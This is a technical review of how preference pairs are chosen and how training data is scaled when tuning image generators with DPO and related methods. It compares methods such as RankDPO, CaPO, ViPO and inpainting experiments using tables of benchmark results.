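Oh and colleagues generate the preferred image from the original prompt and the dispreferred one from an altered prompt, rather than pairing the best image with the worst. For example, they change "a blue house and a purple cat" to "a purple house and a blue cat". Before generating the images, the model adds the same background detail to both prompts so that the images differ mainly in the altered objects. By default, it makes three pairs per prompt. A filter then discards any pair whose preferred image has an average margin of "yes" over "no" below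 0.6, or whose dispreferred image passes every question. The method selects the remaining pair with the highest-scoring preferred image, or drops the prompt if no pairs remain.

The table gives scores for colour, shape and texture on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects and attributes. Untuned Janus-Pro-7B scored 0.418 in the same comparison.

| Prompts | No filter or selection | Filter only | Selection only | Both |
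|---|---|---|---|---|
| With added detail | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.756 |
| Without added detail | 0.618 | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.641 |

Most of the gain came from training on contrasting prompts, before any filtering. Filtering and selection together added a little more, but filtering alone made the result clearly worse when the prompts had no added detail. One possible reason is that a stricter filter leaves fewer training pairs. The filter also accepts some ambiguous pairs, because a preferred image can fail one question and still average above 0.6, and the dispreferred image may fail the same question.

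Using the same model as generator and scorer did little harm. The model's yes-or-no answers matched those of a stronger model, InternVL3.5-14B, 87% of the time, and filtering with the stronger model gave the same attribute score of 0.756.

The altered prompts produce two images that differ in one important respect and little else. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a related rule for language models, which chooses the pair with the largest score gap after adjusting for how different the two responses are. A pair with a large gap may also differ in many irrelevant ways, and the model then has to learn which difference mattered.

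### When the scores tie

A selection rule cannot work if the reward model gives many candidates the same score. *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes reward models that output a number directly, such as HPSv3, from those that write the score as text, such as UnifiedReward. When used to choose the best of eight generated posters, UnifiedReward often gave different posters identical scores, so the paper's supplement calls it unsuitable for this task. A written score is limited to the values the model tends to write, while a direct output or a probability can separate images that differ slightly.

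Ties limit how much a larger pool can help. If a quarter of a generator's images receive the top score, two or more candidates in a pool of eight will share it 63% of the time, and the developer has to choose among them at random. However large N becomes, the winner's average rank can't exceed the 87.5th percentile, the middle of the top quarter. Without ties, the best of 64 would average the 98th.

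Lai and colleagues found that multimodal models struggled to pick the best of eight images directly when the images were similar, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose the first image if it was good enough. To build their own preference data, they asked three models to compare each pair twice, with the order of the images reversed the second time. Human experts checked 1,000 of the pairs. Where all six judgements agreed, the experts confirmed 87.2% of the labels and contradicted 4.6%. Allowing one tie or one dissenting judgement increased the data from 20,000 pairs to 70,000 but lowered the confirmed share to 78.6%.

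Lai and colleagues also filtered candidates before these comparisons. For film posters, they had a smaller model rank each prompt's six images six times, and kept a pair only if the two images came in the same order in at least five rankings. Repeating the rankings can expose random errors, but not a bias that affects every ranking in the same way. The filter cut 450,000 possible pairs to 164,000.

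### Training on the whole ranking

In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) train on every candidate instead of only the best and the worst. Their dataset, Syn-Pic, has four images for each of 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade each generate one of the four, so the images differ in generator as well as seed.

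Five reward models compare every pair of images generated for a prompt. Each image takes part in 15 comparisons, three per reward model, and is ranked by the share it wins, φ. Karthik and colleagues estimate that generating the images cost about $186 and scoring them cost under $20. They estimate that the human labels in Pick-a-Pic would cost $47,950, assuming five cents for each of 959,000 comparisons.

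Their training method, RankDPO, applies the DPO loss to all six pairs for a prompt and multiplies each by a weight:

weight(i, j) = |2^φ_i − 2^φ_j| · |1/log(1 + rank_i) − 1/log(1 + rank_j)|

The first factor is large when the reward models clearly separate the two images. The second discounts lower ranks, so that a mistake involving the top image costs more than one between the third and fourth. If all five reward models agree on the order, the four values of φ are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the weights divide up as follows:

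| Ranks in the pair | 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight | 45% | 29% | 12% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

RankDPO uses the middle of the ranking but gives it little weight. The best-versus-worst pair still carries nearly half of the weight, and pairs that include the top image carry 86%. When the reward models disagree, the values of φ move closer together and the prompt receives less weight.

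Training raised SDXL's score on GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts, colours and positions, from 0.55 to 0.61, and that of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 0.70 to 0.74. In a user study on 450 prompts, people preferred the tuned SDXL both to the original and to a version tuned with DPO on Pick-a-Pic. To separate the effects of the data and the loss, Karthik and colleagues trained several versions of SDXL and measured how well they followed the long prompts of DPG-Bench:

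| Training of SDXL | Prompt-following score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.65 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 |
| DPO, labels from HPSv2.1 | 78.04 |
| DPO, labels from five reward models | 78.84 |
| DPO, pairs weighted by the first factor only | 79.15 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 |

Ordinary DPO with the five reward models accounts for 4.2 points of the improvement. Using the full ranking adds 0.4, of which the discount for lower ranks contributes 0.1. Both gains are small compared with the one-point gain from random labels. The source of the images mattered more for visual quality. When all four images came from SDXL with different seeds, RankDPO scored 0.74 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.81 with four generators and 0.72 for the untuned model. Some of the improvement in appearance therefore probably came from learning to imitate other generators.

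*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* drops pairs altogether. Its method, Diffusion LAIR, converts the scores r_i of a prompt's N candidates into weights

w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ) − 1/N

where τ controls how strongly the best scores stand out. Training improves the denoising of images with positive weights and worsens it for those with negative weights, and a penalty sets a finite target for each change. No weight can fall below −1/N, so one disastrous image counts no more than any other poor one. At the top, a single image can take almost all of the positive weight if its score is far above the rest. The method therefore limits the influence of an extreme loser but not of an overrated winner.

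### Pairing under several reward models

Which candidate is best depends on the reward model, because some measure beauty and others measure how well the image matches the prompt. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues used DPO to train SDXL on pairs chosen with VILA, which scores aesthetics. The tuned model beat the original in 81.8% of comparisons scored with VILA, but in only 46.4% of those scored with VQAScore, which measures prompt match.

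Adding up the scores is the simplest remedy, but the developer then has to decide how many points of beauty are worth one point of accuracy. Lee and colleagues' method, CaPO, avoids this choice by using Pareto fronts. One image dominates another if it scores at least as well under every reward model. The upper front contains the images that no other candidate dominates, and the lower front contains those that dominate no other candidate. CaPO removes any image that is on both fronts, then draws the preferred image from the upper front and the dispreferred one from the lower.

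Consider five pictures of the moon and the cow with made-up scores out of ten:

| Picture | Match to prompt | Beauty | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | Upper |
| B | 6 | 6 | Upper |
| C | 3 | 9 | Upper |
| D | 2 | 4 | Lower |
| E | 4 | 2 | Lower |

CaPO may pair C with E, although C matches the prompt less well. Drawing from opposite fronts doesn't guarantee that the preferred image is better in every respect. It may be better on different measures in different pairs, and the generator learns from their combined effect. A stricter approach, which *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes as common for diffusion models, is to generate images until one is best on every measure. If three scores are unrelated, one of 16 candidates is best on all three for only one prompt in 256 on average. Real scores are usually positively correlated, so such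 images are less rare.

The fronts can also be broad. Among 16 candidates with three unrelated scores, the upper and lower fronts each contain six or seven images on average. Each additional reward model widens both fronts, until almost any image may be used as the preferred one.

Lee and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and scored them with VILA, VQAScore and MPS, a model of overall preference. They also tried 8 and 32 images per prompt, and chose 16 as a good trade-off between computation and improvement. When they trained SDXL with CaPO's own loss, which uses scores recalculated as average win rates, choosing pairs from the Pareto fronts instead of by the sum of the scores raised its win rate over the original model from 75.0% to 79.2% by VILA and from 52.5% to 54.6% by VQAScore. The win rate by MPS stayed at 61.2%. They used the same three reward models to choose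 the training pairs and to judge the results, so the higher win rates show a better balance between the scores but not necessarily better pictures. CaPO also raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59, but Lee and colleagues do not report GenEval scores separately for the two selection rules.

### What each rule requires of the scorer

| Rule | Top of the ranking | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
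| Best versus worst | Must be reliable | Not used | Must be reliable, and the faults must be worth learning from |
| Highest versus μ − 2σ | Must be reliable, increasingly so as N grows | Affects only the mean and spread | Must separate poor images from extreme ones |
| OSPO's filter | Preferred image must really match the prompt | The fixed thresholds must mean the same for every prompt | Must detect at least one real fault |
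| RankDPO | Carries most of the weight | Errors cost little | Matters mainly in pairs with the top image |
| CaPO's fronts | Each scorer can put an image on the upper front | Matters where it decides which images dominate others | Each scorer can put an image on the lower front |

Using several reward models gives some protection against an overrated image, but how much depends on how the developer combines them. In Syn-Pic, an image that only one of the five reward models overrates gains at most three wins out of 15. Under CaPO, the same image can reach the upper front through that one score alone, because no other candidate beats it on that score. CaPO removes the image only if it is also on the lower front, for instance by having the lowest score under another reward model. Neither method removes a bias that all the reward models share.

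A developer who doubts the top scores can also choose a preferred image that scores below the highest. In the 400-response experiment of Xiao and colleagues, choosing a preferred response near μ + 2σ did not lower the win rate as long as the rejected one was near μ − 2σ (50.7%, against 49.1% with the highest-scoring response). With images, this would reduce the score gap only a little and would avoid the few candidates most likely to owe their scores to a flaw in the reward model. At N = 16, however, the image closest to μ + 2σ will often be the top candidate anyway.

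## What more pairs, prompts and training rounds add

Once a developer has chosen N and a pairing rule, the next decision is how much to train on. "More data" can mean four different things. Suppose a training set has one pair for each of 10,000 prompts, chosen from 16 candidates per prompt, and the generator trains on every pair once. The developer can double the training in any of these ways:

| Change | Prompts | Images generated | Distinct pairs |
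|---|---|---|---|
| Take a second pair from each prompt's candidates | 10,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| Add 10,000 new prompts | 20,000 | 320,000 | 20,000 |
| Train on the same pairs twice | 10,000 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| Draw fresh pairs from the partly trained generator | 10,000 | 320,000 | 20,000 |

The generator processes 20,000 pairs in every row, so the number of optimisation steps is the same. Experiments that enlarge a dataset often lengthen the training too, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a gain.

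### More pairs or more prompts

Extra pairs from existing candidates take almost no extra computation, but their scores are closer together, so more of them are in the wrong order. If 16 scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst are 3.53 standard deviations apart on average, and with a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, about 92% of such pairs are in the right order. The gap falls to 2.57 and the share to 85% for the second-best and second-worst, and to 1.53 and 73% for the fourth-best and fourth-worst. The extra pairs also share the same prompt, and a generator learns little about hands or spelling from a hundred pairs for "The moon is over the cow".

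A theoretical paper on language models, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), also supports adding new prompts. Its error bound improves more from new prompts than from more samples per prompt if every sample takes the same compute. This advantage shrinks when a new prompt takes a lot of compute to process, but image generators use most of their compute for denoising. The bound covers sampling error but doesn't account for the wider score gap that a larger pool provides.

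Direct tests are scarce. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports one on sonnet writing, in which 325 pairs from 65 prompts gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, while 65 pairs gave a slight improvement. The datasets and the differences are too small to show whether more pairs help.

### Scaling DPO and GRPO on one generator

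Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of scaling on Janus-Pro in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive generator, which builds an image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. They trained it with DPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that draws a group of images for each prompt during training and favours those scoring above the group's average.

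Both methods used 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench and four images per prompt. DPO trained on the best and worst of the four. The in-domain test was T2I-CompBench, which has long, detailed prompts, and the out-of-domain test was GenEval, which has short prompts beginning "a photo of". The table gives the overall score on each test.

| Reward model | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
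|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned image verifier | 53.1 | 55.1 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO scored higher than GRPO in-domain with every reward model, but lower out-of-domain with every reward model tested there. Training with DPO and either HPS or ImageReward left Janus-Pro slightly worse on GenEval than before. The highest in-domain score came from a reward that used the benchmark's own metrics.

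UnifiedReward gave the best GenEval score with both methods. It was also the best of three reward models at picking one of four GenEval images without any training, scoring 84.5 against 82.4 for ImageReward and 82.1 for HPS. Tong and colleagues suggest that training with a reward model that generalises well helps the generator generalise too. The ranking is the same in all three comparisons, but with only three reward models, the match could be due to chance.

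The scaling experiments used only HPS. They drew more images per prompt, added new prompts written by GPT-4o in the same categories, or repeated the training. Each extra DPO round used fresh pairs from the updated model, which also became the new reference model. Extra GRPO rounds updated the reference model in the same way.

| Setting | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, GRPO |
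|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 4 images, 5,600 prompts | 53.9 | 77.3 | 50.5 | 79.2 |
| 8 images per prompt | 55.2 | 79.2 | 51.1 | 80.3 |
| 12 images per prompt | 54.4 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 79.0 |
| 16 images per prompt | 52.9 | 75.3 | 52.0 | 78.5 |
| Twice the prompts | 54.1 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 80.3 |
| Three times the prompts | 54.3 | 79.3 | 51.1 | 78.2 |
| One extra round | 55.1 | 77.6 | 50.7 | 79.4 |
| Two extra rounds | 55.2 | 78.2 | 51.3 | 78.8 |
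| Three extra rounds | 55.3 | 77.5 | 51.5 | 78.2 |

(The paper's table prints 55.17 for DPO on GenEval with 8 images, which repeats the in-domain figure. The category scores average 79.2, in line with the gain given in the text.)

DPO improved on both benchmarks when N rose from 4 to 8. At 16 it did worse than at 4, and on GenEval it scored 2.7 points below the untuned model. Tong and colleagues attribute the gain at 8 to sharper contrast within the pairs and the drop at 16 to bias from excessive sampling. GRPO kept improving in-domain as group size increased, but its GenEval score also peaked at a group size of 8.

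Almost all of DPO's in-domain gains came from one of the six categories, spatial relations. The spatial score was 25.3 before scaling, 36.4 with 8 images, 25.9 with 16, 33.1 with twice the prompts and 34.1 after one extra round. Across the other five categories, the unscaled run averaged 59.6, higher than every scaled-up run (58.2 to 59.3). With the other reward models, unscaled runs had spatial scores of 30.4 to 40.8, so the unscaled HPS run may have scored low by chance.

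Adding prompts improved GenEval scores most steadily, but much of the gain reversed an earlier loss. DPO on the original prompts had lowered the score for object positions from 76.3 to 67.3, and doubling the prompts raised it to 77.0. Doubling the prompts also doubled the compute, including for training, so longer training may explain part of the benefit. Going from 4 to 8 images raised the total compute by only 78%, because the number of pairs stayed the same.

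One extra round of DPO improved in-domain results more than tripling the prompts did, and used about two thirds of the compute. Tripling the prompts produced the larger gain on GenEval. These results fit the idea that new prompts broaden what a generator learns and extra rounds refine it on familiar prompts, but the evidence is weak because the differences are only one or two points.

### Fresh pairs and repeated pairs

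An extra round adds both fresh pairs and more training. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) separates the two by comparing two versions of DPO training for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both using the best and worst of 24 images. In one version the original model generates all the images, and in the other an updated model takes over every 40 steps. The second version raised PickScore more and did better on compositional prompts, so fresh pairs helped even with the same pairing rule and group size.

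*DreamBoothDPO* (2025), which tunes generators to depict a particular subject, offers a reason: pairs chosen with the initial model may no longer reflect meaningful preferences once the model has changed. If the generator has stopped drawing five-legged cows, it can learn little more from pairs that penalise them.

The benefit fades over repeated rounds. In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (2025), initial DPO improved another generator's GenEval score by 9%, and training on regenerated rankings raised the gain to 11%. With *DreamBoothDPO*, 5 or 10 rounds improved prompt-following further but noticeably reduced image fidelity. *BideDPO* (2025) reports improvement up to the third round and a drop in the fourth. It suggests the drop occurs because the generator fits the quirks of its own images and of the scoring model, and because the two images in a pair become too similar as the generator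 improves.

Repeating old data can also make results worse. *POET* (2025) trains language models that rewrite prompts for an image generator, using about 60,000 examples in rounds of 10,000. All metrics rose for six rounds, by which point training had covered the data once. After that, the images kept getting closer to the prompts, but their quality and aesthetics declined. The generator was not trained, so this is weak evidence about how often a generator can reuse a pair.

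### A few hundred good pairs

In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained on only 512 pairs. The preferred images are professional photographs from HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3. An older inpainting model makes each dispreferred image by repainting the most prominent part of the photograph, and the result usually looks worse than the original. The two images therefore differ mainly in that region, and nobody has to label them.

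Chen and colleagues started with 25,096 photographs and kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. Dropping pairs with a PickScore gap below 0.02 left 4,041, from which they took the 512 with the highest-scoring photographs. Before DPO, a first training stage makes the photographs more likely relative to images that the generator is currently producing. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 show how much depends on that stage:

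| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 |
| DPO on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 |
| DPO on 512 photograph pairs | 20.74 | 6.11 |
| First stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 |
| First stage, then DPO on 512 photograph pairs | 21.04 | 7.33 |

The full recipe matches or beats DPO trained on a dataset more than a thousand times larger. DPO trained on only the 512 pairs improves PickScore about a quarter as much as DPO on the larger dataset. The recipe does use more data than the 512 pairs, because its first stage draws new images from the generator throughout. The HPSv3 figures deserve less weight because HPSv3 was trained on the collection that supplied the photographs. However, in a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained this way to both the original model and a DPO-tuned version.

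Chen and colleagues then varied the size of the set. Going from 256 to 512 pairs improved most of the automatic scores, and larger sets brought diminishing returns. They conclude that the quality of the photographs matters more than their number. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because a larger set includes photographs that PickScore ranked lower. Larger sets also got fewer passes, because the other training settings were kept fixed. DPO ran for 1,000 steps of 256 pairs, which is 500 passes over 512 pairs but 250 over 1,024.

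Quality is likely to matter here because a good photograph gives the generator a better target, while the label on a pair of flawed images records only which is less bad. Removing all the filters, including the cut to 512, lowered PickScore from 21.04 to 20.88 and ImageReward from 0.38 to 0.22, although the unfiltered set was presumably much larger. Replacing the photographs with popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai raised PickScore to 21.57 and HPSv3 to 8.67, so the advantage does not depend on the images being real.

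Chen and colleagues' training method may also have limited the benefit of more pairs. They updated only small sets of added weights, which may have had little capacity to learn more. The 500 passes also gave a small adapter ample opportunity to fit the set, even though each pass adds new noise to the images.

Small sets of generated images can also be enough to improve a model. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) compared training sets of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and its method produced a substantial improvement even with 10,000.

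### A million cleaner pairs

In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that more pairs help when the pairs are consistent. They scored Pick-a-Pic's pairs with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor, and all five gave the same image the higher score in only 20.79% of pairs. Their explanation is that many preferred images are better in one way, such as beauty, but worse in another, such as matching the prompt. Such pairs give the generator conflicting training signals, and adding more of them does not resolve the conflict.

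The 20.79% figure probably overstates the problem, since scorers also make mistakes. Five independent scorers that were each right 73% of the time would agree on only 21% of pairs, even if one image in each pair were better in every respect. Many pairs may also be near-ties. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that most of Pick-a-Pic's pairs have a small preference margin.

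To cope with noisy pairs, Li and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss. Let p be the output of the sigmoid in that loss, which is the probability that the generator, relative to the reference model, implicitly assigns to the labelled order. Ordinary DPO minimises −log p. Their version, Poly-DPO, minimises

loss = −log p + α(1 − p)

The name comes from expanding −log p as a polynomial series in (1 − p), whose first term the new term adjusts. The strength with which a pair pushes on the generator becomes (1 − p)(1 + αp):

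| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (α = 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| α = 8 | 1.62 | 2.50 | 0.82 |
| α = −0.5 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

In ordinary DPO, a pair that the generator ranks firmly against the label (p = 0.1) affects the update almost twice as much as a pair it ranks neither way (p = 0.5). With α = 8, the first pair has only about two thirds as much effect as the second, so mislabelled or contradictory pairs have less relative influence. A negative α reduces the influence of pairs the generator already ranks correctly, which helps when the pairs are trivially easy.

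Li and colleagues got their best results on Pick-a-Pic with Poly-DPO's α set to 8. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 42.3 on GenEval before tuning, 43.0 after ordinary DPO and 49.9 after Poly-DPO. For SDXL, the scores were 55.6, 58.0 and 60.3. The old dataset therefore contained usable information that ordinary DPO had not extracted.

The new ViPO-Image-1M dataset has one million image pairs and one million prompts, compared with Pick-a-Pic's 59,000 prompts. The pairs are split equally among aesthetics, prompt match, text in images, portraits and composition. For prompt match, one generator makes both images, using an altered prompt for the dispreferred one. The other categories mostly compare images from different recent generators, and vision-language models choose most of the winners. In a small check against human annotators, a vision-language model agreed with the majority on 84.0% of image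 pairs, compared with 74.9% for the average annotator.

On this dataset, values of α between −1 and 1 made no significant difference, so Li and colleagues used ordinary DPO. They take the lack of difference as evidence that the data are clean. But they had first fine-tuned the generator on the preferred images, which they did not do with Pick-a-Pic, and the different starting point could also have changed the best α.

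Their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 allow a closer comparison of the two datasets. The table shows gains over the untuned model on prompts from the same four test collections. The Pick-a-Pic rows average the results for the four collections, and the ViPO rows are based on 300 prompts sampled from each.

| Training | PickScore gain | ImageReward gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on Pick-a-Pic | 0.38 | 0.22 |
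| Poly-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary DPO on ViPO | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuning on ViPO's preferred images | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary DPO on ViPO | 1.30 | 0.84 |

With the same loss, the newer pairs gave clearly larger gains, but changing the loss on the old pairs helped more. The largest single gain came from fine-tuning on the preferred images alone, without comparisons. Much of ViPO's advantage therefore seems to come from better images to imitate. The pattern is the same for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 with fine-tuning and to 0.83 after DPO.

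The evidence that cleaner data scale better is less direct. Li and colleagues report that ordinary DPO on existing data levels off as the number of pairs grows. The project page for *ViPO* (2026) describes continuing improvement when the new loss and data are combined, but this changes several things at once, including the loss, the images and the prompts.

A narrower test compares DPO on a single category of 200,000 pairs with DPO on all one million pairs, in both cases after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on all categories. The full set gave a GenEval score of 0.83, against 0.79 to 0.81 for single categories, and 70% accuracy on words in images, against 57% to 67%. On the long prompts of DPG-Bench, the prompt-match category alone scored 88.6, against 87.7 for the full set. Adding other kinds of pairs can therefore help overall while slightly weakening a specialised skill.

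### Which results can be compared

More data of the same kind helped little in several of these experiments. Tripling the number of prompts raised Janus-Pro's in-domain score by only 0.4 points, and Chen and colleagues gained little beyond 512 pairs. For language models, Aouad and colleagues' law also predicts steeply diminishing returns, but from adding comparisons to train a reward model. Shen and colleagues plotted sample-scaling curves for inpainting.

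Chen et al. and Li et al. also agree that DPO works better after a stage that moves the generator towards the preferred images. Both used preferred images that the generator had not made, and DPO alone produced less than half of the full recipe's gain in PickScore. Janus-Pro was trained on its own images, so there was no such gap between the generator's output and the preferred images.

The dataset sizes at which returns diminish are not comparable across these studies. Tong and colleagues paired the best and worst of a few images, as ranked by HPS, and trained for more steps when they used more prompts. Chen and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so a larger set meant fewer passes over each pair. Li and colleagues' pairs come mostly from generators much stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5, and vision-language models labelled many of the pairs. The success with 512 photographs doesn't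 show that 512 pairs of a generator's own images would be enough.

Photographs and images from a stronger generator can also supply correct examples of things that the generator being tuned never produces itself.

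## Measuring the trends across models, benchmarks and judges

Shen and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the amount of training data separately. They repeated each experiment with two generators, two benchmarks and five evaluators, which helps to separate trends in the data from quirks of one generator, benchmark or evaluator. Their study appeared at ICLR in 2026, and they extended it the same year in *Follow-Your-Preference++*.

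### The inpainting experiments

In inpainting, the user masks part of a picture and the model fills it in to fit both the surroundings and a prompt. For example, if the user masks part of the sky in a photograph of a cow and writes the prompt "The moon is over the cow", a good result puts a moon in the gap, matches the scene's light and leaves no visible seam. Different seeds produce different fillings, so a developer can score and pair them as with whole images.

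The candidates for one prompt are identical outside the mask, so the two images in a pair have fewer irrelevant differences, and their scores probably differ less too.

Shen and colleagues tuned two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. BrushNet is a diffusion model built on a U-Net, an older network design, with a separate branch that processes the masked image. FLUX.1 Fill, from Black Forest Labs, is a flow-matching model built on a transformer. The two differ in architecture and training loss, so a trend that appears in both is unlikely to depend on a particular architecture or loss.

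The generator produced 16 candidates for each masked image and prompt from the BrushData collection. A reward model chose the best and worst candidates, and the generator then trained on these pairs for 2,000 DPO steps. In the first comparison, only the reward model changed between runs.

The nine reward models are PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward, VQAScore, UnifiedReward, CLIPScore, Aesthetic and Perception Encoder. CLIPScore measures how closely CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt align, while Aesthetic predicts visual appeal from CLIP's vectors. Perception Encoder is a newer image-and-text model trained similarly to CLIP. A tenth set of pairs came from an ensemble that averages each candidate's rank under all nine models.

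The two controls were the generator before DPO and a version trained on randomly chosen pairs. The second control shows how much DPO changes the generator when the labels contain no information.

The benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench, supply masked images and prompts. BrushBench comes from the same work as BrushNet and BrushData, so its pictures are probably more like the training data than those in EditBench, which comes from a separate project. Both generators score much lower on EditBench.

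GPT-4 was the main judge. It received the original image, the mask, the prompt and the result, and gave up to 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for structural coherence and 30 for matching the prompt.

### Reward models compared at 16 candidates

The table shows GPT-4's average scores out of 100.

| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
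|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| CLIPScore | 79.7 | 57.5 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Aesthetic | 81.6 | 58.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| ImageReward | 80.3 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.3 | 57.2 | 84.0 | 67.4 |
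| Perception Encoder | 80.3 | 57.3 | 84.0 | 68.0 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The best reward model depended on the generator. PickScore's pairs improved BrushNet by 3.3 points on BrushBench and 2.5 on EditBench, while HPSv2's improved it by only about half a point on each. For FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2's pairs gave the largest gains, 0.8 and 1.2 points. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid, detailed pictures, which BrushNet already produces and FLUX.1 Fill does not.

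Training on random pairs lowered all four scores by at most 0.4 points. The larger gains in the table therefore came from the labels rather than from DPO training itself. When Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL on random labels, its prompt-following score rose by a point, but most of their training images came from other generators.

The random pairs also show that some automatic scores are too noisy to rank the tuned models. With BrushNet on EditBench, the version trained on random pairs had the highest VQAScore and a higher CLIPScore than eight of the ten versions trained on chosen pairs.

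Training on one reward model's preference pairs can lower the score from another. Training BrushNet on PickScore's pairs raised its PickScore on BrushBench from 22.13 to 22.25 but lowered its HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32. For FLUX.1 Fill, training on HPSv2's pairs raised the average PickScore slightly more than training on PickScore's own pairs did. Either both reward models give higher scores to similar changes in FLUX.1 Fill's output, or training on HPSv2's pairs changed the generator more.

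Even the successful runs raised PickScore only slightly. Under PickScore's own formula, a gap of 0.12 between two images means a 53% chance that a user prefers the higher-scoring one. The same model's score from GPT-4 rose by 3.3 points, a larger number, but there is no way to convert between the two scales, so neither figure shows how much better the pictures would look to people.

### Scorers that fail on their own pairs

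If a reward model chooses the training pairs, its own score for the generator should rise. Shen and colleagues treat this as a basic test of reliability. Each row below shows one scorer's average scores for three versions of FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench.

| Scorer | No training | Random pairs | Scorer's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 27.476 | 27.475 | 27.605 |
| PickScore | 22.327 | 22.328 | 22.341 |
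| Perception Encoder | 25.945 | 25.944 | 25.951 |
| CLIPScore | 26.244 | 26.239 | 26.233 |
| VQAScore | 9.081 | 9.077 | 9.075 |

CLIPScore and VQAScore fell below both controls. Perception Encoder passed here but failed on EditBench. Shen and colleagues suggest that the broad pretraining behind CLIPScore and Perception Encoder is too coarse for the task, and that VQAScore's single question is too simple. They stopped using all three as evaluators in the scaling experiments.

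The failures are very small, and weak training may explain some of them. Every run in this comparison used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The final version of FLUX.1 Fill, trained on the ensemble's pairs with a learning rate 100 times higher, reached a CLIPScore of 26.436 on BrushBench and a VQAScore of 9.152. Both scores can therefore improve when the generator changes enough.

VQAScore also has little room to rise. The values near 9.1 appear to be probabilities multiplied by ten, so the untrained FLUX.1 Fill already averages about 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. As a result, the preferred image is often chosen because of a tiny difference in score between candidates.

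The generator must also be able to learn what the chosen images have in common. If a scorer ranks similar fillings by accidental details that differ from prompt to prompt, the generator learns little more from its labels than from random ones. A preference for vivid colour is much easier to learn because it applies to almost every prompt. A scorer with a consistent bias can therefore pass this test more easily than an unbiased but noisy one, so passing is weak evidence that a scorer recognises good pictures.

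### Raising the number of candidates and pairs

For the scaling experiments, Shen and colleagues kept three ways of choosing pairs: HPSv2, PickScore and the ensemble. They first searched for a suitable learning rate and β, then varied either the number of candidates or the amount of training data while holding the other fixed.

Shen and colleagues ran 12 series of training runs, one for each combination of three selection methods, two generators and two kinds of scaling. They evaluated each series on both benchmarks with five judges (Aesthetic, ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and GPT-4), which gives 120 curves. These curves are not independent tests, because ten come from each series.

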